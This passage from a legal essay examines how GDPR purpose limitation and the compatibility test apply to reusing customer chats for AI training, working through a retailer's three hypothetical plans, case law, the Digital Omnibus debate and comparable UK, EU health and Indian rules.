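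Each approach can be abused. A retailer that must describe every stage separately could call the first stage of its pricing plan "training a model to classify support messages" and describe the pricing in another document, but if it may describe the stages together, it could use an attractive product to excuse a careless choice of training data. The EDPB's approach handles the first problem better than the others do, because an authority can ask what the retailer already intended to do with the model. It also distinguishes the repair plan from the sale plan, which involve almost the same training but differ in who gets the model.

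### The retailer's plans in both vocabularies

The table describes each of the retailer's plans twice, first as its developers might in a project proposal and then from the point of view of a customer whose chats the plan would use.

| Plan | The developer's description | The customer's description |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Fine-tune our support assistant on 400,000 past chats to reduce errors about delivery days | The shop uses my messages to teach its assistant to answer other customers. It is not trying to find out anything about me, and my orders and bills stay the same. There is some risk that the assistant will repeat something I wrote. |
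| Sale | Develop a customer-service model from existing support data and license it to other firms | The shop uses my messages to make a product and sells it to companies I have never dealt with. They are not trying to find out anything about me either, but if the model repeats something I wrote, strangers may read it. |
| Pricing | Use support data to segment customers and optimise prices | The shop reads my messages to work out whether I am ill or short of money, and then changes what I pay. |

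The repair and sale plans look like two versions of one project when described in the developer's terms, and the pricing plan looks like ordinary business analysis. In the customer's terms, the pricing plan is very different from the other two, and the sale plan differs from the repair plan mainly in who receives the result.

The customer's vocabulary has its own weaknesses. Someone who disliked the repair plan might complain that the shop was feeding her pregnancy to an AI. This would be true in that her chat was among the training examples, but it would leave out whether anybody was likely to learn about the pregnancy as a result. She may also not know that a model can retain parts of its training data and that other people can sometimes extract them, as the EDPB warns. Similarly, most of Digi's subscribers would have thought an extra copy of their records was an irrelevant technical detail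 until an outsider got into it. A good description gives the developer's facts and explains what they mean for the person concerned.

### Whose description the law uses

The CNIL defines a purpose as "the aim of the use of personal data", and in data protection law that aim is the controller's. A customer has her own reasons for writing to a shop, but the shop decides what it wants from her message afterwards. A description of the new purpose therefore has to say what the controller is trying to achieve.

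The data subject's point of view comes in mainly through the compatibility test, which covers the context of collection and the consequences of the new use. This would be enough if the test always applied. Under the 2013 opinion it more or less did, because the Working Party required all further processing to be compatible with the original purpose. Under Digi, the test doesn't apply if the new purpose is found to be identical to the original one. A controller can therefore prevent anyone from weighing what its customers expected by getting its description of the two purposes as identical accepted.

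One sentence in the judgment might close this gap. The CJEU told the national court to determine both purposes "taking into account the criteria" of the compatibility test and all the circumstances. Read literally, this means that people's expectations and the consequences for them help determine what the new purpose is, as well as whether it is compatible. But the CJEU did not develop the idea, and its analysis of the test database relied on why Digi had created the database, without discussing how a subscriber would have described it.

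The law therefore combines the data subject's point of view with the controller's, and regulators weigh them differently. The Working Party leaned towards the data subject, while the CNIL's list of capabilities leans towards the developer. Some mixture is unavoidable, since each side knows things the other does not. The weakness is that the controller's description can settle the matter before the data subject's is considered.

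### Choosing a fair description

No official method exists for choosing a description, but controllers can make the choice less arbitrary. The simplest precaution is to describe the original purpose before looking at the new use, and then describe the new use in the same detail. If the retailer has concluded that it collected the chats for "dealing with customers' problems and correcting what causes them", it should not broaden this to "customer service" once it wants to sell a model.

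It also helps to check what else a shared description would cover. "Making the business work better" covers both refunding a customer and training the chat assistant, but it also covers the pricing plan, so it is a poor reason for treating the first two as the same purpose. "Correcting the mistakes that customers complain about" covers the repair plan but not the pricing plan. It would need some stretching to cover the sale plan, since the mistakes would be other firms'. The Working Party already required the original purpose to be described in enough detail to show what it does not include, and this check applies the same requirement to the new use.

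A determined drafter could still find wording that allows a favoured plan and excludes only the embarrassing ones. The description should therefore state who will receive the data or the model, what they could learn from it about a particular person, and what they might do to that person as a result. These details distinguished the pregnancy predictions from the lawnmower offer, and one department's medical check from the other's. The description can usually omit the brand of model and the training method, unless either affects one of these answers.

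If the two vocabularies still give different results, it is safer to treat the purpose as new and carry out the compatibility test. In most cases this means the controller has to do an assessment and explain a little more to the people concerned, and a closely related use can still pass, as the guidance in Digi suggests. The retailer would then treat even the repair plan as a new purpose.

This advice is harder to follow when calling a purpose new has heavier consequences. The ICO's *What does data protection law say about the compatible reuse* explains that, under the UK GDPR, an organisation that collected data with consent cannot rely on the general compatibility test for a new purpose. It needs fresh consent unless the purpose falls within a short list of exceptions in the legislation. The organisation therefore has a much stronger incentive to insist that its purpose hasn't changed,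 and the description of the new use may be the only point on which anyone can challenge it.

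## Checking whether legislation has already settled the question

A controller that concludes that its AI use has a new purpose may not have to judge whether that purpose is compatible with the original one, because a legislature may already have done so. A law can declare a class of uses acceptable, forbid everything outside a fixed list, or give the decision to a public body. If the law approves a class of uses, the controller still has to work out whether its use belongs to that class, which is sometimes no easier than judging compatibility.

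### Research and statistics

AI developers are most likely to be tempted by the exception for scientific research and statistics in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR. According to an EDPB factsheet (2026), it covers even data that an organisation collected for a purpose unrelated to research. The organisation can skip the compatibility test, but it still needs a legal basis and suitable safeguards.

The safeguards in Article 89 require researchers to use no more personal data than they need. They must replace names and other identifiers with codes if the research can still succeed that way, and use data that no longer identify anyone if those are enough. The vegetable-box retailer would therefore have to remove names and addresses from its 400,000 chats before studying them, unless the study needed those details. Identifying details can be hard to find, because a customer may mention her street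 or her sister's wedding in the middle of a complaint.

Training a model is statistical in the mathematical sense, since the model's numbers summarise patterns across many examples, but recital 162 of the GDPR uses the term more narrowly. The result of statistical processing must be aggregate data, and nobody may use it to support decisions about a particular person. A forecast of how many boxes the retailer will sell in March would qualify, but the pricing plan would not, because its purpose is to decide what each customer pays.

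Arguing that the new use is research is more promising. Under Recital 159, the term should be read broadly to include technological development, applied research and privately funded research. In April 2026 the EDPB published draft guidelines with six factors for recognising scientific research. According to Pearl Cohen's *EDPB adopts guidelines on processing personal data for scientific research*, a project that meets all six is presumed to be research, and if any are missing, the controller has to justify calling it research.

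Stephenson Harwood's *The European Data Protection Board releases new guidelines* reports that research for profit can qualify, but internal analytics carried out only for marketing or product promotion cannot. Cuatrecasas' *Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research* warns that the presumption ends if a project shifts towards commercial uses, and that the controller then has to assess compatibility. The two law firms' summaries are consistent if we distinguish why the research is done from how the data is used. A company that hopes to profit from a study may still be doing research, but using the same records in a product is a different activity.

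Suppose the retailer and a university test an explanation for why language models misread delivery dates. They use chats with the names removed, and publish the method and the results, including the failures. They would have a good case. In the repair plan, the retailer would adjust an existing model until it made fewer mistakes with the shop's deliveries. Its engineers might use the same techniques as the university, but nobody outside the shop would learn anything or be able to check the work. The sale plan has the same problem, and most commercial training probably does too. A developer that publishes a new training method has a better argument, at least for the experiments behind the publication.

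Governments have noticed the temptation to call everything research. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) includes a recital that bases the classification on "objective characteristics of the research activity", so the controller's own declaration is not enough to settle it. This text is a February draft that later drafts have replaced.

### Laws that authorise a different purpose

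EU or national law can also allow a new purpose without the compatibility test in Article 6(4), if the law is a necessary and proportionate way of protecting one of the public interests listed in Article 23, such as public security, taxation or court proceedings.

The CJEU applied this rule in *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023). A Swedish construction company had built an office building for a client, Per Nycander, and sued over the bill. Nycander disputed the number of hours worked and wanted to see the electronic staff register, which recorded who had been on site and when. Swedish tax law required the builder to keep the register so that the tax authority could check for undeclared work. The builder objected that settling an invoice was unrelated to that purpose.

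The CJEU agreed that producing the register in court would be processing for a different purpose. But Swedish procedural law allowed courts to order the production of documents, and Article 23 covers both the protection of court proceedings and the enforcement of civil claims. Such a law could therefore justify the change of purpose without anyone having to show that tax control and an invoice dispute were closely related purposes.

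The legislation had replaced the comparison of purposes, but the Swedish court still had to assess whether this disclosure was proportionate. The CJEU told it to weigh the workers' interests against the client's need for evidence, and to consider whether other evidence, such as witnesses, would be enough. If the court needed the register, it should consider removing names or restricting who could see it.

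Article 59 of the EU's AI Act authorises developers to reuse personal data in regulatory sandboxes, which are testing programmes that public authorities supervise. The system being built must serve a substantial public interest in an area such as disease detection, transport safety or energy, so an assistant that tracks vegetable deliveries would not qualify. The developer must also show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough, keep the data in an isolated environment, take no decisions about the people concerned, and delete the data afterwards.

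The legal scholar Douwe Korff objects to exceptions in Article 10 of the AI Act, which covers training data, according to *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), Lawgent's summary of his paper. He thinks the exceptions weaken purpose limitation and the rules on sensitive data where people most need those protections.

### The British list of compatible purposes

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 inserted Article 8A, which keeps a compatibility test much like the EU's and adds a list of purposes that automatically count as compatible. The list includes giving a public body data it has asked for and needs for its official tasks, detecting crime, responding to emergencies, protecting vulnerable people, assessing tax and meeting a legal obligation.

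AI training is not on the list. A minister can add entries through regulations that Parliament must approve, but only to protect certain public interests, so a general entry for AI training would be hard to defend. An entry for fraud detection models, for example, would be easier to defend.

Article 8A provides separately for research, which the Act defines broadly to include any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded and whether or not it is a commercial activity. A British developer therefore has somewhat more room than a European one to describe its training as research, although regulators and courts have ample room to dispute what "reasonably" covers.

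A list like this works best for situations that come up often and look alike. When the police ask a shop for a suspected burglar's address, the staff would gain little by comparing the purpose of making deliveries with that of investigating crime, but they still have to decide whether the disclosure is necessary.

### Permits for health data

The European Health Data Space Regulation (2025) takes the decision away from the organisation that wants the data. Most of its rules on secondary use (using health records for something other than treating the patient) will apply from March 2029.

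A company that wants to train a diagnostic model on hospital records will have to apply to a national health data access body, explaining its purpose, which data it needs and how it will protect them. The body will check the purpose against a list that includes health research, which covers training and testing algorithms and AI systems. If the body grants a permit, the company will work on the records inside a secure computing environment and take out only results that contain no personal data. The Regulation also lets patients opt out and forbids users to try to re-identify them, a ban that the Council's February draft cites as a model example.

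Nobody may use the records to advertise, to raise someone's insurance premium or to offer them worse terms for goods and services. The last ban doesn't apply to the retailer's pricing plan, because its customers mentioned their illnesses in ordinary shop chats, which are outside this system. It would apply if the plan used hospital records.

The permit has an advantage over self-assessment because the body that decides does not profit from the answer, but it means delay and paperwork for applicants. The system also takes little account of what a patient had in mind when she saw her doctor. If she objects, she has to know about the scheme and opt out.

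### India's closed list

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act (2023) has no compatibility test and no general ground of legitimate interests. An organisation may process personal data with the person's consent or for one of the "legitimate uses" listed in Section 7. These include state benefits, legal obligations, medical emergencies, disasters and some employment purposes, but not commercial AI training. The implementing rules of November 2025 gave organisations eighteen months to prepare for most of the Act's duties.

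The first item on the list lets an organisation use data for the specified purpose for which someone volunteered it, if she has not objected. In the Act's example, a customer gives a pharmacy her phone number and asks for a receipt by text message, and the pharmacy may use the number to send it. If the pharmacy wanted to train a model on its customers' records, it would ordinarily have to ask them first, even if the model were harmless and the safeguards were good.

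This is much easier to apply than the European test, but it makes the description of the original purpose even more important. An Indian company in Digi's position could not argue that its test database was a compatible new use. It would have to argue that testing was part of providing the subscription, or rely on consent or a listed use. Companies are therefore more tempted to stretch the original purpose or to ask for very broad consent at the start.

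The Act's strict rules also have large exceptions. The Act does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves, so it may not require a developer to justify scraping someone's restaurant reviews. It also exempts research and statistics that meet official standards, as long as nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person. For scraped posts, Indian law may therefore protect people less than the GDPR does.

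### The Digital Omnibus: what the Commission proposed

The EU is now debating whether to write AI into the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend several digital laws to make complying with them less expensive. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the advertised saving at €5 billion by 2029. Two of the amendments are relevant here.

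The first, a new Article 88c, would state that a controller may rely on legitimate interests as the legal basis for processing personal data to develop and operate an AI system or model. Taylor Wessing's *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025) notes an exception where other EU or national law requires consent. The processing would still have to be necessary and pass a balancing test. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* lists the safeguards the Commission attached: data minimisation, transparency and an unconditional right to object.

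The second amendment concerns purpose compatibility, but only for archiving, research and statistics. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets the current and proposed wording of Article 5(1)(b) side by side. Under the current wording, these purposes are not considered incompatible if the safeguards are in place. The Commission proposes to treat them as compatible "independent of the conditions of Article 6(4)".

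This would change little on its own, because the EDPB already tells researchers they can skip the compatibility test. Its effect depends on what counts as research, and the Commission also proposed a definition that would allow research to serve a commercial interest. A broad reading of that definition could help AI developers more than Article 88c would, because it would exempt them from the test.

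### The Council changes its mind

National governments in the Council at first resisted Article 88c. Agence Europe (2026) reported in April that their latest draft explicitly opposed it. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that what remained of the Commission's reforms had mostly moved into recitals and EDPB guidance.

Ireland took over the chair of the Council in July, and by September a draft had leaked that restored the provision as Article 88bis. ETUCE, which represents Europe's teaching unions, objected in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the draft had dropped safeguards in the Commission's text, including data minimisation, transparency, the right to object and protections for children.

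The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, in document ST 14756/2026. According to Cornelißen, Article 88bis allows controllers to process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. Controllers must still carry out the balancing test, which is part of that legal basis. The article also requires safeguards and applies the right to object in Article 21 of the GDPR to all AI processing, whatever the legal basis.

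That right covers more kinds of processing than the Commission's, but it is harder to use. Article 21 normally covers only processing based on legitimate interests or a public task, so someone whose data a company processes under a contract would gain a right she does not have today. But in most cases she would have to give reasons relating to her own situation, and the company could refuse if it had compelling grounds. The Commission's version had neither restriction.

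The Council would also allow health data and other sensitive information to remain in training data, but only if it is there incidentally. A company that finds such data would have to delete it or, if it cannot, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This could help the retailer with the repair plan, since getting the delivery days right doesn't require knowing that a customer is pregnant, but not with the pricing plan, in which the retailer would look for illness on purpose.

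Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Their votes are poor evidence that they opposed the AI clause. Germany reportedly complained about trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, and campaigners name it among the clause's supporters.

### Whether the compatibility test would survive

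Article 88c and Article 88bis both address legal basis. The Commission's article contains no exemption from purpose limitation, and Cornelißen's account of the Council's article mentions none. A recital that accompanied the provision in the February draft also suggests that purpose limitation still applies, because it requires a controller relying on legitimate interests to meet "all other requirements and principles" of the GDPR, which include purpose limitation.

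On this reading, the compatibility test would survive except for research and statistics, where it hardly applies now. The retailer could cite Article 88bis to show that improving its assistant is a legitimate interest, but it would still have to show that training on the chats is compatible with dealing with customers' problems and correcting their causes.

A developer could argue that Article 88bis is itself one of the laws that displace the test under Article 6(4). It might point out that Article 23 includes important economic interests of the EU, and that the Omnibus is meant to serve competitiveness. The argument looks weak because Article 88bis would let each company pursue its own interests, whereas the law in *Norra Stockholm Bygg* gave courts a specific power for a recognised public interest, and a judge controlled its use. Still, a sentence confirming that Article 6(4) continues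 to apply would avoid several years of litigation.

The provision could also weaken the compatibility test without amending it. That test and the balancing test for legitimate interests both depend on what people expect and how the processing affects them. Once the law names AI development as a legitimate interest, a regulator may find it awkward to accept a company's balancing and then call the same training incompatible. For scraped posts, Article 88bis would matter most if training counts as their original purpose, because the legal basis would then be the main obstacle.

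### The dispute over the proposal

Supporters say the amendment would clarify an uncertain position. Developers already rely on legitimate interests because they cannot realistically get consent from everyone whose words appear in a large training set, but a regulator could disagree years later. White quotes the Irish minister Thomas Byrne, who said the package would reduce compliance costs and boost innovation "while maintaining established policy goals". The February draft also gives examples of training that would benefit the public, such as detecting and removing bias.

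Even sympathetic readers doubt that the drafting provides this certainty. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, welcomes parts of the Commission's package but points out that member states could reintroduce a consent requirement. It also criticises the vague phrase "where appropriate" and the failure to define the "operation" of AI. If "operation" covers everything a company does with a finished model, the provision extends well beyond training to uses like the pricing plan.

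The sharpest objection comes from noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna that Max Schrems founded. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement published two days after the Council's vote, describes the text as a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that the law would automatically assume an overriding legitimate interest whenever a company trains or uses AI, so companies could use almost anything they had collected over past decades, including old chats and the data of people who were never their customers. In noyb's view, the Council's safeguards add nothing because the articles they refer to apply anyway.

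According to White, the Council answers that the text clarifies the lawful ground for processing and the need to maintain safeguards. Cornelißen's reading of the balancing test is a more direct reply to noyb. It also fits the EDPB's final guidance on legitimate interests, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), adopted on 10 November 2026. Under that guidance, a controller has to show that its interest is legitimate, that the processing is necessary and that the data subject's interests do not take precedence. Article 88bis is most naturally read as settling the first of these and leaving the other two open.

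noyb therefore seems to overstate the legal effect. Its warning about decades of old data would come true only if the balancing test and purpose limitation both gave way, and the statement does not explain why the second would. It is more persuasive about what might happen in practice. ETUCE makes the point more carefully when it says that the article risks creating a presumption that AI processing is valuable to society, which would tilt the balance from the start. Companies carry out the first assessment themselves, and they would be likely to treat such a presumption as an answer. noyb is also largely right about the safeguards, apart from the extension of the right to object to other legal bases.

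In a joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, called the Commission's version of the amendment unnecessary because the EDPB had already accepted legitimate interests as a possible basis for training in an earlier opinion. According to Addleshaw Goddard, they asked for several clarifications if the amendment went ahead, including how to carry out the assessment, handle objections and inform people. Agence Europe described the same authorities as in favour, provided there were safeguards. The accounts differ in emphasis, but in both the authorities accept the legal basis in principle.

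If the authorities are right, supporters and opponents are both exaggerating what the article does, but the authorities may be understating its effect. An EDPB opinion guides regulators and can change, whereas an article of the GDPR binds the courts. Moving an idea from an opinion into the GDPR would therefore strengthen a developer's position even if the wording stayed the same.

Some of the people who would apply the rule dislike it. In a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent (Kitson, 2026, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*). The GDPR already allows this in some cases, so they may partly be objecting to the present law.

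### Where the legislation stands

The European Parliament has not yet adopted its position, which is expected in February 2027. Its members have submitted more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR proposals, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores the amendments by their effect on privacy. Parliament, the Council and the Commission can start negotiating only after Parliament has agreed on its own text.

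In the meantime, the current GDPR applies. None of the retailer's plans fits an existing exception in EU law, so the retailer has to assess for itself whether they are compatible with the original purpose of the data.

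## Weighing whether the new purpose is compatible

If the purpose is new and no legislation has settled the matter, the controller must apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4) of the GDPR. It must consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for data subjects, and the safeguards. Other factors can also count, and Article 6(4) does not specify how much weight each factor carries.

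Past decisions offer little help with weighing compatibility. When Biega checked a public tracker of GDPR penalties in August 2023, only one case cited Article 6(4), and the controller in that case had not done the compatibility test. Most of the worked examples still come from the Article 29 Working Party, which used them to illustrate a way of thinking and warned that different facts could change the result.

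### The link between the purposes

Two purposes are most clearly linked when the new use follows from the old one. In one of the Working Party's examples, a government department requires some employees to pass a security clearance and keeps the certificates so that auditors can check that it did. There would be nothing to audit without the clearances, so the purposes are closely linked. In another, a bus company has its drivers blow into a breathalyser before each shift and secretly uses the recorded times to find out who arrives late. Checking punctuality is unrelated to checking for alcohol, even though the drivers and the machine are the same.

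A model's link to the original purpose depends on what the finished model will do and for whom. If it will answer the same kinds of questions for the same customers, its link to their old chats is fairly close. The link is weaker if the model will do a different task, and weaker still for a general-purpose model, because nobody has chosen its tasks yet. Biega suggests that the controller should perhaps assume the purposes are incompatible if the task changes completely, for example from recommending films to predicting users' ages, and nobody can find a way to measure the link.

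A new use does not share the original purpose just because it uses the same data or technique, or because it serves a good cause. The Working Party imagined a supermarket that searches its loyalty-card records for customers who buy a lot of alcohol or fatty food, and sends them health leaflets as part of a government campaign. Educating customers may be useful, but it is not closely related to selling them groceries.

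### The context and the relationship

This factor covers what the controller promised, what is customary in that kind of relationship, and how free people were to refuse. The Working Party wanted a stricter assessment where people had little choice, as with the bus drivers, who were legally required to take the test. A duty of confidentiality also narrows what the controller may do. In one example, a doctor's wife runs a travel agency, and he tells her which patients have just left hospital so that she can offer them "Get Well Quick" breaks. The patients could reasonably assume that he held their details only to treat them.

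The same training run may therefore be acceptable on messages to a greengrocer but not on messages to a therapist or on emails that employees had to write for work. Finding out what people would expect takes separate work. Expectations also become outdated, and Biega points out that even a seemingly compatible purpose may no longer be appropriate after a long time.

The context in which data were published affects whether a new use is compatible, though people often overlook it. The Working Party described an acupuncturist in a small town whose patients agreed to let him post their names and medical conditions on his website as testimonials. An online health-food business then searched the web for people with such conditions and sent them advertisements. This was probably incompatible, because the patients had shared their details to recommend a practitioner. A developer that scraped the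 same page to train an AI model would be less intrusive, because it would not want to contact anyone, but it would still take medical details from a page meant for the acupuncturist's prospective patients.

### The nature of the data

Article 6(4) mentions criminal records and the special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The Working Party added other kinds of data that need care, such as location and communications data, and wanted controllers to consider whether the people involved were children or otherwise vulnerable. The more sensitive the data, the fewer new uses are compatible, although the Working Party did not rule them out even for highly sensitive data.

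Developers can misjudge this factor if they look only at a database's field labels. The vegetable-box retailer has no field for health, but its customers mention coeliac disease and pregnancies in their chats. Judging by the typical record is also a mistake, because a message about a miscarriage is just as sensitive when thousands of other messages are about tomatoes.

Sensitive facts can also be predicted from data that don't contain them. Biega cites research that predicted people's sexual orientation from their film ratings, and suggests building a predictor for each special category to see whether the new use makes such predictions more accurate. Training the predictors requires some people to disclose these facts, so Biega proposes using volunteers' data. The British version of the test may make inferences harder to overlook, because the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* refers to the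 nature of the processing, whereas the GDPR refers to the nature of the data.

Article 9 of the GDPR separately bans processing special categories of data. A controller that passes the compatibility test still needs one of the exceptions to that ban, such as explicit consent, to process this data.

### The consequences for data subjects

The Working Party considered good and bad effects, including decisions by third parties, discrimination, and the distress of losing control over personal information. It counted uncertainty against the controller and asked whether the controller could have reached its goal with less harm.

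Training can affect someone in the data in two main ways. Somebody may use the finished model to make a decision about her, or the model may repeat her words to a stranger. A developer can test for repetition by trying to extract training data from the model. It cannot assess later decisions until it knows how people will use the model, which is hard to predict for general-purpose models. A less harmful method may also be available. If a few hundred invented chats would teach an assistant the delivery days equally well, the retailer would struggle to explain why it needs real ones.

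Controllers are likely to overestimate the benefits by counting those that go to people other than the data subjects. A better assistant helps future customers, but someone who stopped buying vegetables two years ago gains nothing from it. A use that benefits the data subjects can also harm them. In one example, a housing department wants to search housing grant claims for addresses with several claimants, to find illegally divided houses without fire precautions. The tenants might be safer, or they might face penalties. The Working Party called this a borderline case and suggested telling tenants about their fire-safety obligations and giving them time to comply before passing on their data.

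### The safeguards

Safeguards can compensate for weaknesses in other parts of the compatibility assessment. The Working Party particularly emphasised functional separation, which means ensuring that nobody can use the data to take decisions about the individuals in them. For a training project, this could mean removing names and account numbers, keeping the training copy away from staff who deal with customers, and deleting it afterwards. The developer can also leave out sensitive messages, tell people about the plan and let them refuse before training starts.

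Ordinary security is easy to overrate here. Encryption, which Article 6(4) gives as an example of a safeguard, keeps outsiders from reading the chats but does not stop the retailer from using them to set prices.

Another mistake is to treat data as anonymous because the names have been removed. In one of the Working Party's examples, a government department publishes detailed statistics on rape victims in a conservative neighbourhood, wrongly believing that nobody can identify them. Relatives recognise some of the women. Their community rejects them, and one takes her own life. People could reasonably have expected the department to compile statistics, but they would also have expected the anonymisation to be foolproof.

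### How the factors combine

Some cases are easy because every factor points to the same answer, so any sensible weighting gives the same result. A company installs a camera at its entrance, with a sign saying it is for security. The footage shows the receptionist smoking and chatting near the door and, together with complaints, suggests that she often misses telephone calls. The Working Party found a strong indication that using the footage to check on her work was incompatible with the original purpose. Security and job performance are unrelated, she would not expect the camera to monitor her work, she has little power against her employer, and she might face disciplinary action.

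The factors are more mixed in the vehicle-recall example. A car manufacturer discovers a fault that could cause serious accidents, and the national vehicle registry gives it the current owners' contact details. The legislation does not clearly provide for sharing the data with a third party. But the owners' safety is at stake, the details are not very sensitive, and a contract forbids the manufacturer from using them for anything else, such as marketing. The Working Party thought the use was likely to be compatible.

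The Working Party gives an example of safeguards offsetting signs that a new purpose is incompatible. A transport department wants to know where drivers are speeding, which a telephone company could work out from the locations of its customers' phones. Most customers would not expect this use, and location data are fairly sensitive, so the Working Party saw a strong initial indication of incompatibility. But the company anonymises the data before handing them over, tests whether anyone can be re-identified and consults the people affected. The department uses the results to plan traffic-calming measures, and road deaths fall. Because the risk to individuals is so low, few concerns remain. The example is weaker evidence than it may seem that safeguards can offset incompatibility, because properly anonymised data are no longer personal data, and most safeguards reduce the risk to individuals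 much less.

A single consideration can also outweigh several others. In one of the Working Party's examples, a school gives the contact details of pupils aged 8 to 13 and their parents to a non-profit organisation that runs a workshop on using the internet safely. The workshop fits the school's educational purpose and would probably help the children. But the school could have told the families about it directly, and the Working Party took the unnecessary transfer as a sign of incompatibility. It warned against reducing the test to "a mechanical check".

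The school and the vehicle registry both passed contact details to an outside organisation to benefit the people concerned, yet the Working Party reached opposite conclusions. The registry could arguably have posted the recall letters itself, an option the Working Party did not discuss. The danger of a crash presumably made the transfer easier to accept. Weighing the factors case by case is useful in an emergency, but it also lets a controller emphasise whichever factor suits it. A controller can partly address this by recording which facts would reverse its conclusion, so that others can check them.

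### The retailer's three plans

The table compares the retailer's plans with its reconstructed original purpose, which was dealing with customers' problems and correcting what causes them.

| Factor | Repair | Sale | Pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Fairly close, since the assistant's mistakes cause problems for customers | Weak, since the model would deal with other firms' problems | None |
| Context | Customers asked a shop for help, and it did not mention AI | The same, and they have never dealt with the buyers | They explained an illness or a late payment to get help |
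| Nature of the data | Mostly routine, with some details about health and money | The same | The retailer wants the details about health and money |
| Consequences | A small risk that the assistant repeats something | The same risk among strangers, and uses the retailer cannot foresee | Higher bills for some customers |
| Possible safeguards | Removing names and sensitive details, testing for leaks, an opt-out | The same, with contractual limits on buyers | Very few, since the retailer has to know who each customer is |
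| Likely result | Compatible with the safeguards | Incompatible | Clearly incompatible |

The repair plan should pass with these safeguards, but only narrowly. Its link to the original purpose is weaker if that purpose covered only packing and delivery, and customers had no warning about AI. In its favour, the plan is not meant to affect any particular customer, and customers who still use the shop may get better answers.

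Leaving the health details in the chats could reverse this result. The assistant does not need them to get delivery days right, so the retailer would be risking its customers' privacy for no benefit and would also have to comply with Article 9. Software can remove many of these details but will miss some, so someone should check a sample by hand. If the retailer sold only gluten-free boxes to people with coeliac disease, almost every chat would point to a diagnosis, and even the repair plan would probably need consent.

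An opt-out would help the repair plan most. The retailer could email its customers and give them a month to refuse before training starts. A right to refuse afterwards would help less, because removing one person's data from a trained model is expensive. An opt-out would help the sale plan only modestly, since many people never change a default and the purpose would still be unrelated to their complaints. It would barely help the pricing plan, because a customer who was too ill to read the email could pay more.

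Involving a third party does not always change the result. If the retailer gave the repaired assistant to its courier to answer the same customers' questions about the same deliveries, the original and new purposes would remain closely linked, and a contract could limit what the courier did with the assistant. If the retailer licensed the assistant to other grocers, the repair plan would become the sale plan and would need a new assessment. Selling the chats would be worse, because the buyers could read them. The sale plan might become acceptable if the retailer could truly anonymise the chats before training, as the telephone company did with its location data.

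The pricing plan would look better if the retailer used the chats to find customers in difficulty and offer them a discount. But the supermarket's health leaflets were also well meant, and the Working Party expected some recipients to feel singled out or pressured. The retailer could avoid this by advertising a hardship discount and letting customers apply.

### Whether a compatible use needs its own legal basis

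Suppose the retailer relied on its contract with each customer as the legal basis for handling the chats, because it had to deal with complaints about deliveries. Training an assistant is hardly necessary to perform those contracts. If the training is compatible with the original purpose, does the retailer still need another legal basis for it?

According to Recital 50 of the GDPR, a new purpose that is compatible with the original one does not need a separate legal basis. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (van Binsbergen, Steketee et al., 2025) follows this reading and lets the controller apply the original legal basis to the new purpose.

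The argument against relying on Recital 50 is that recitals help to interpret the GDPR but are not binding, as ISW Legal's *Recital 50 Further Processing of Personal Data* notes, whereas Article 6(1) is binding and requires a legal basis. Most legal bases are also tied to a purpose. Consent to a newsletter covers only the newsletter, and the contract basis covers only what is necessary to perform the contract. The Working Party insisted on both compatibility and a legal basis, but it did so under the 1995 Directive, which contained no statement like the one in Recital 50.

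The United Kingdom has moved away from the recital. According to the ICO's *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*, the regulator changed its position in October 2022, and organisations now have to consider whether a new purpose needs a new legal basis. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* then added a sentence to the UK GDPR making clear that compatibility alone does not make processing lawful. That change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Magrath's *Data use and access act 2025*.

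The recital is hard to dismiss in the EU because it is clearly worded and discusses this exact situation. The retailer would still be wise to identify a legitimate interest in the training and carry out the balancing test. The extra work should be modest because, according to the law firm Wiggin, the ICO expects in its guidance that the two assessments will overlap. Customers would also gain the right to object that comes with legitimate interests.

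### Attempts to formalise the test

A program that applied Article 6(4) would save controllers work and might treat similar cases alike. Kostadinova tried to build one with machine learning in *Purpose limitation under the GDPR*, a master's thesis at Tilburg University. The thesis uses 60 cases, half from the Working Party's examples and the rest mostly from regulators and courts. Kostadinova described each case with 13 yes-or-no features, such as whether people had been informed and whether the controller had more power than they did, and trained several simple programs to predict whether a use was compatible.

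Always answering "incompatible" would have been right in 63% of the cases, and the best programs reached 86%. Kostadinova called this promising but warned that the programs might be fitted too closely to so few cases. They were trained on nine-tenths of the cases and predicted the rest, in rotation, but were not tested on a separate set of new cases. One of the two best programs used only one feature, which Kostadinova took as a reason to review the data and the features.

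Another problem was that some cases were two versions of the same example, with and without valid consent. A program could therefore score well partly by learning that consent makes a use acceptable, which the GDPR already provides for. The features also required judgement. Kostadinova was unsure whether a supermarket has power over a customer who would lose her loyalty card by leaving, and whether holiday photographs count as sensitive. A person had to make many of the difficult decisions before the program could start, so Kostadinova concluded that full automation was not possible.

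Biega's experiment with film genres, described earlier, tried to measure only the link between purposes. Its methods work when the task stays the same, but they cannot compare recommending films with predicting someone's age. Biega also knew of no research on how well people expect a model to perform when a company uses their data for a given purpose, so a controller could measure a change in performance without knowing whether the change would surprise them.

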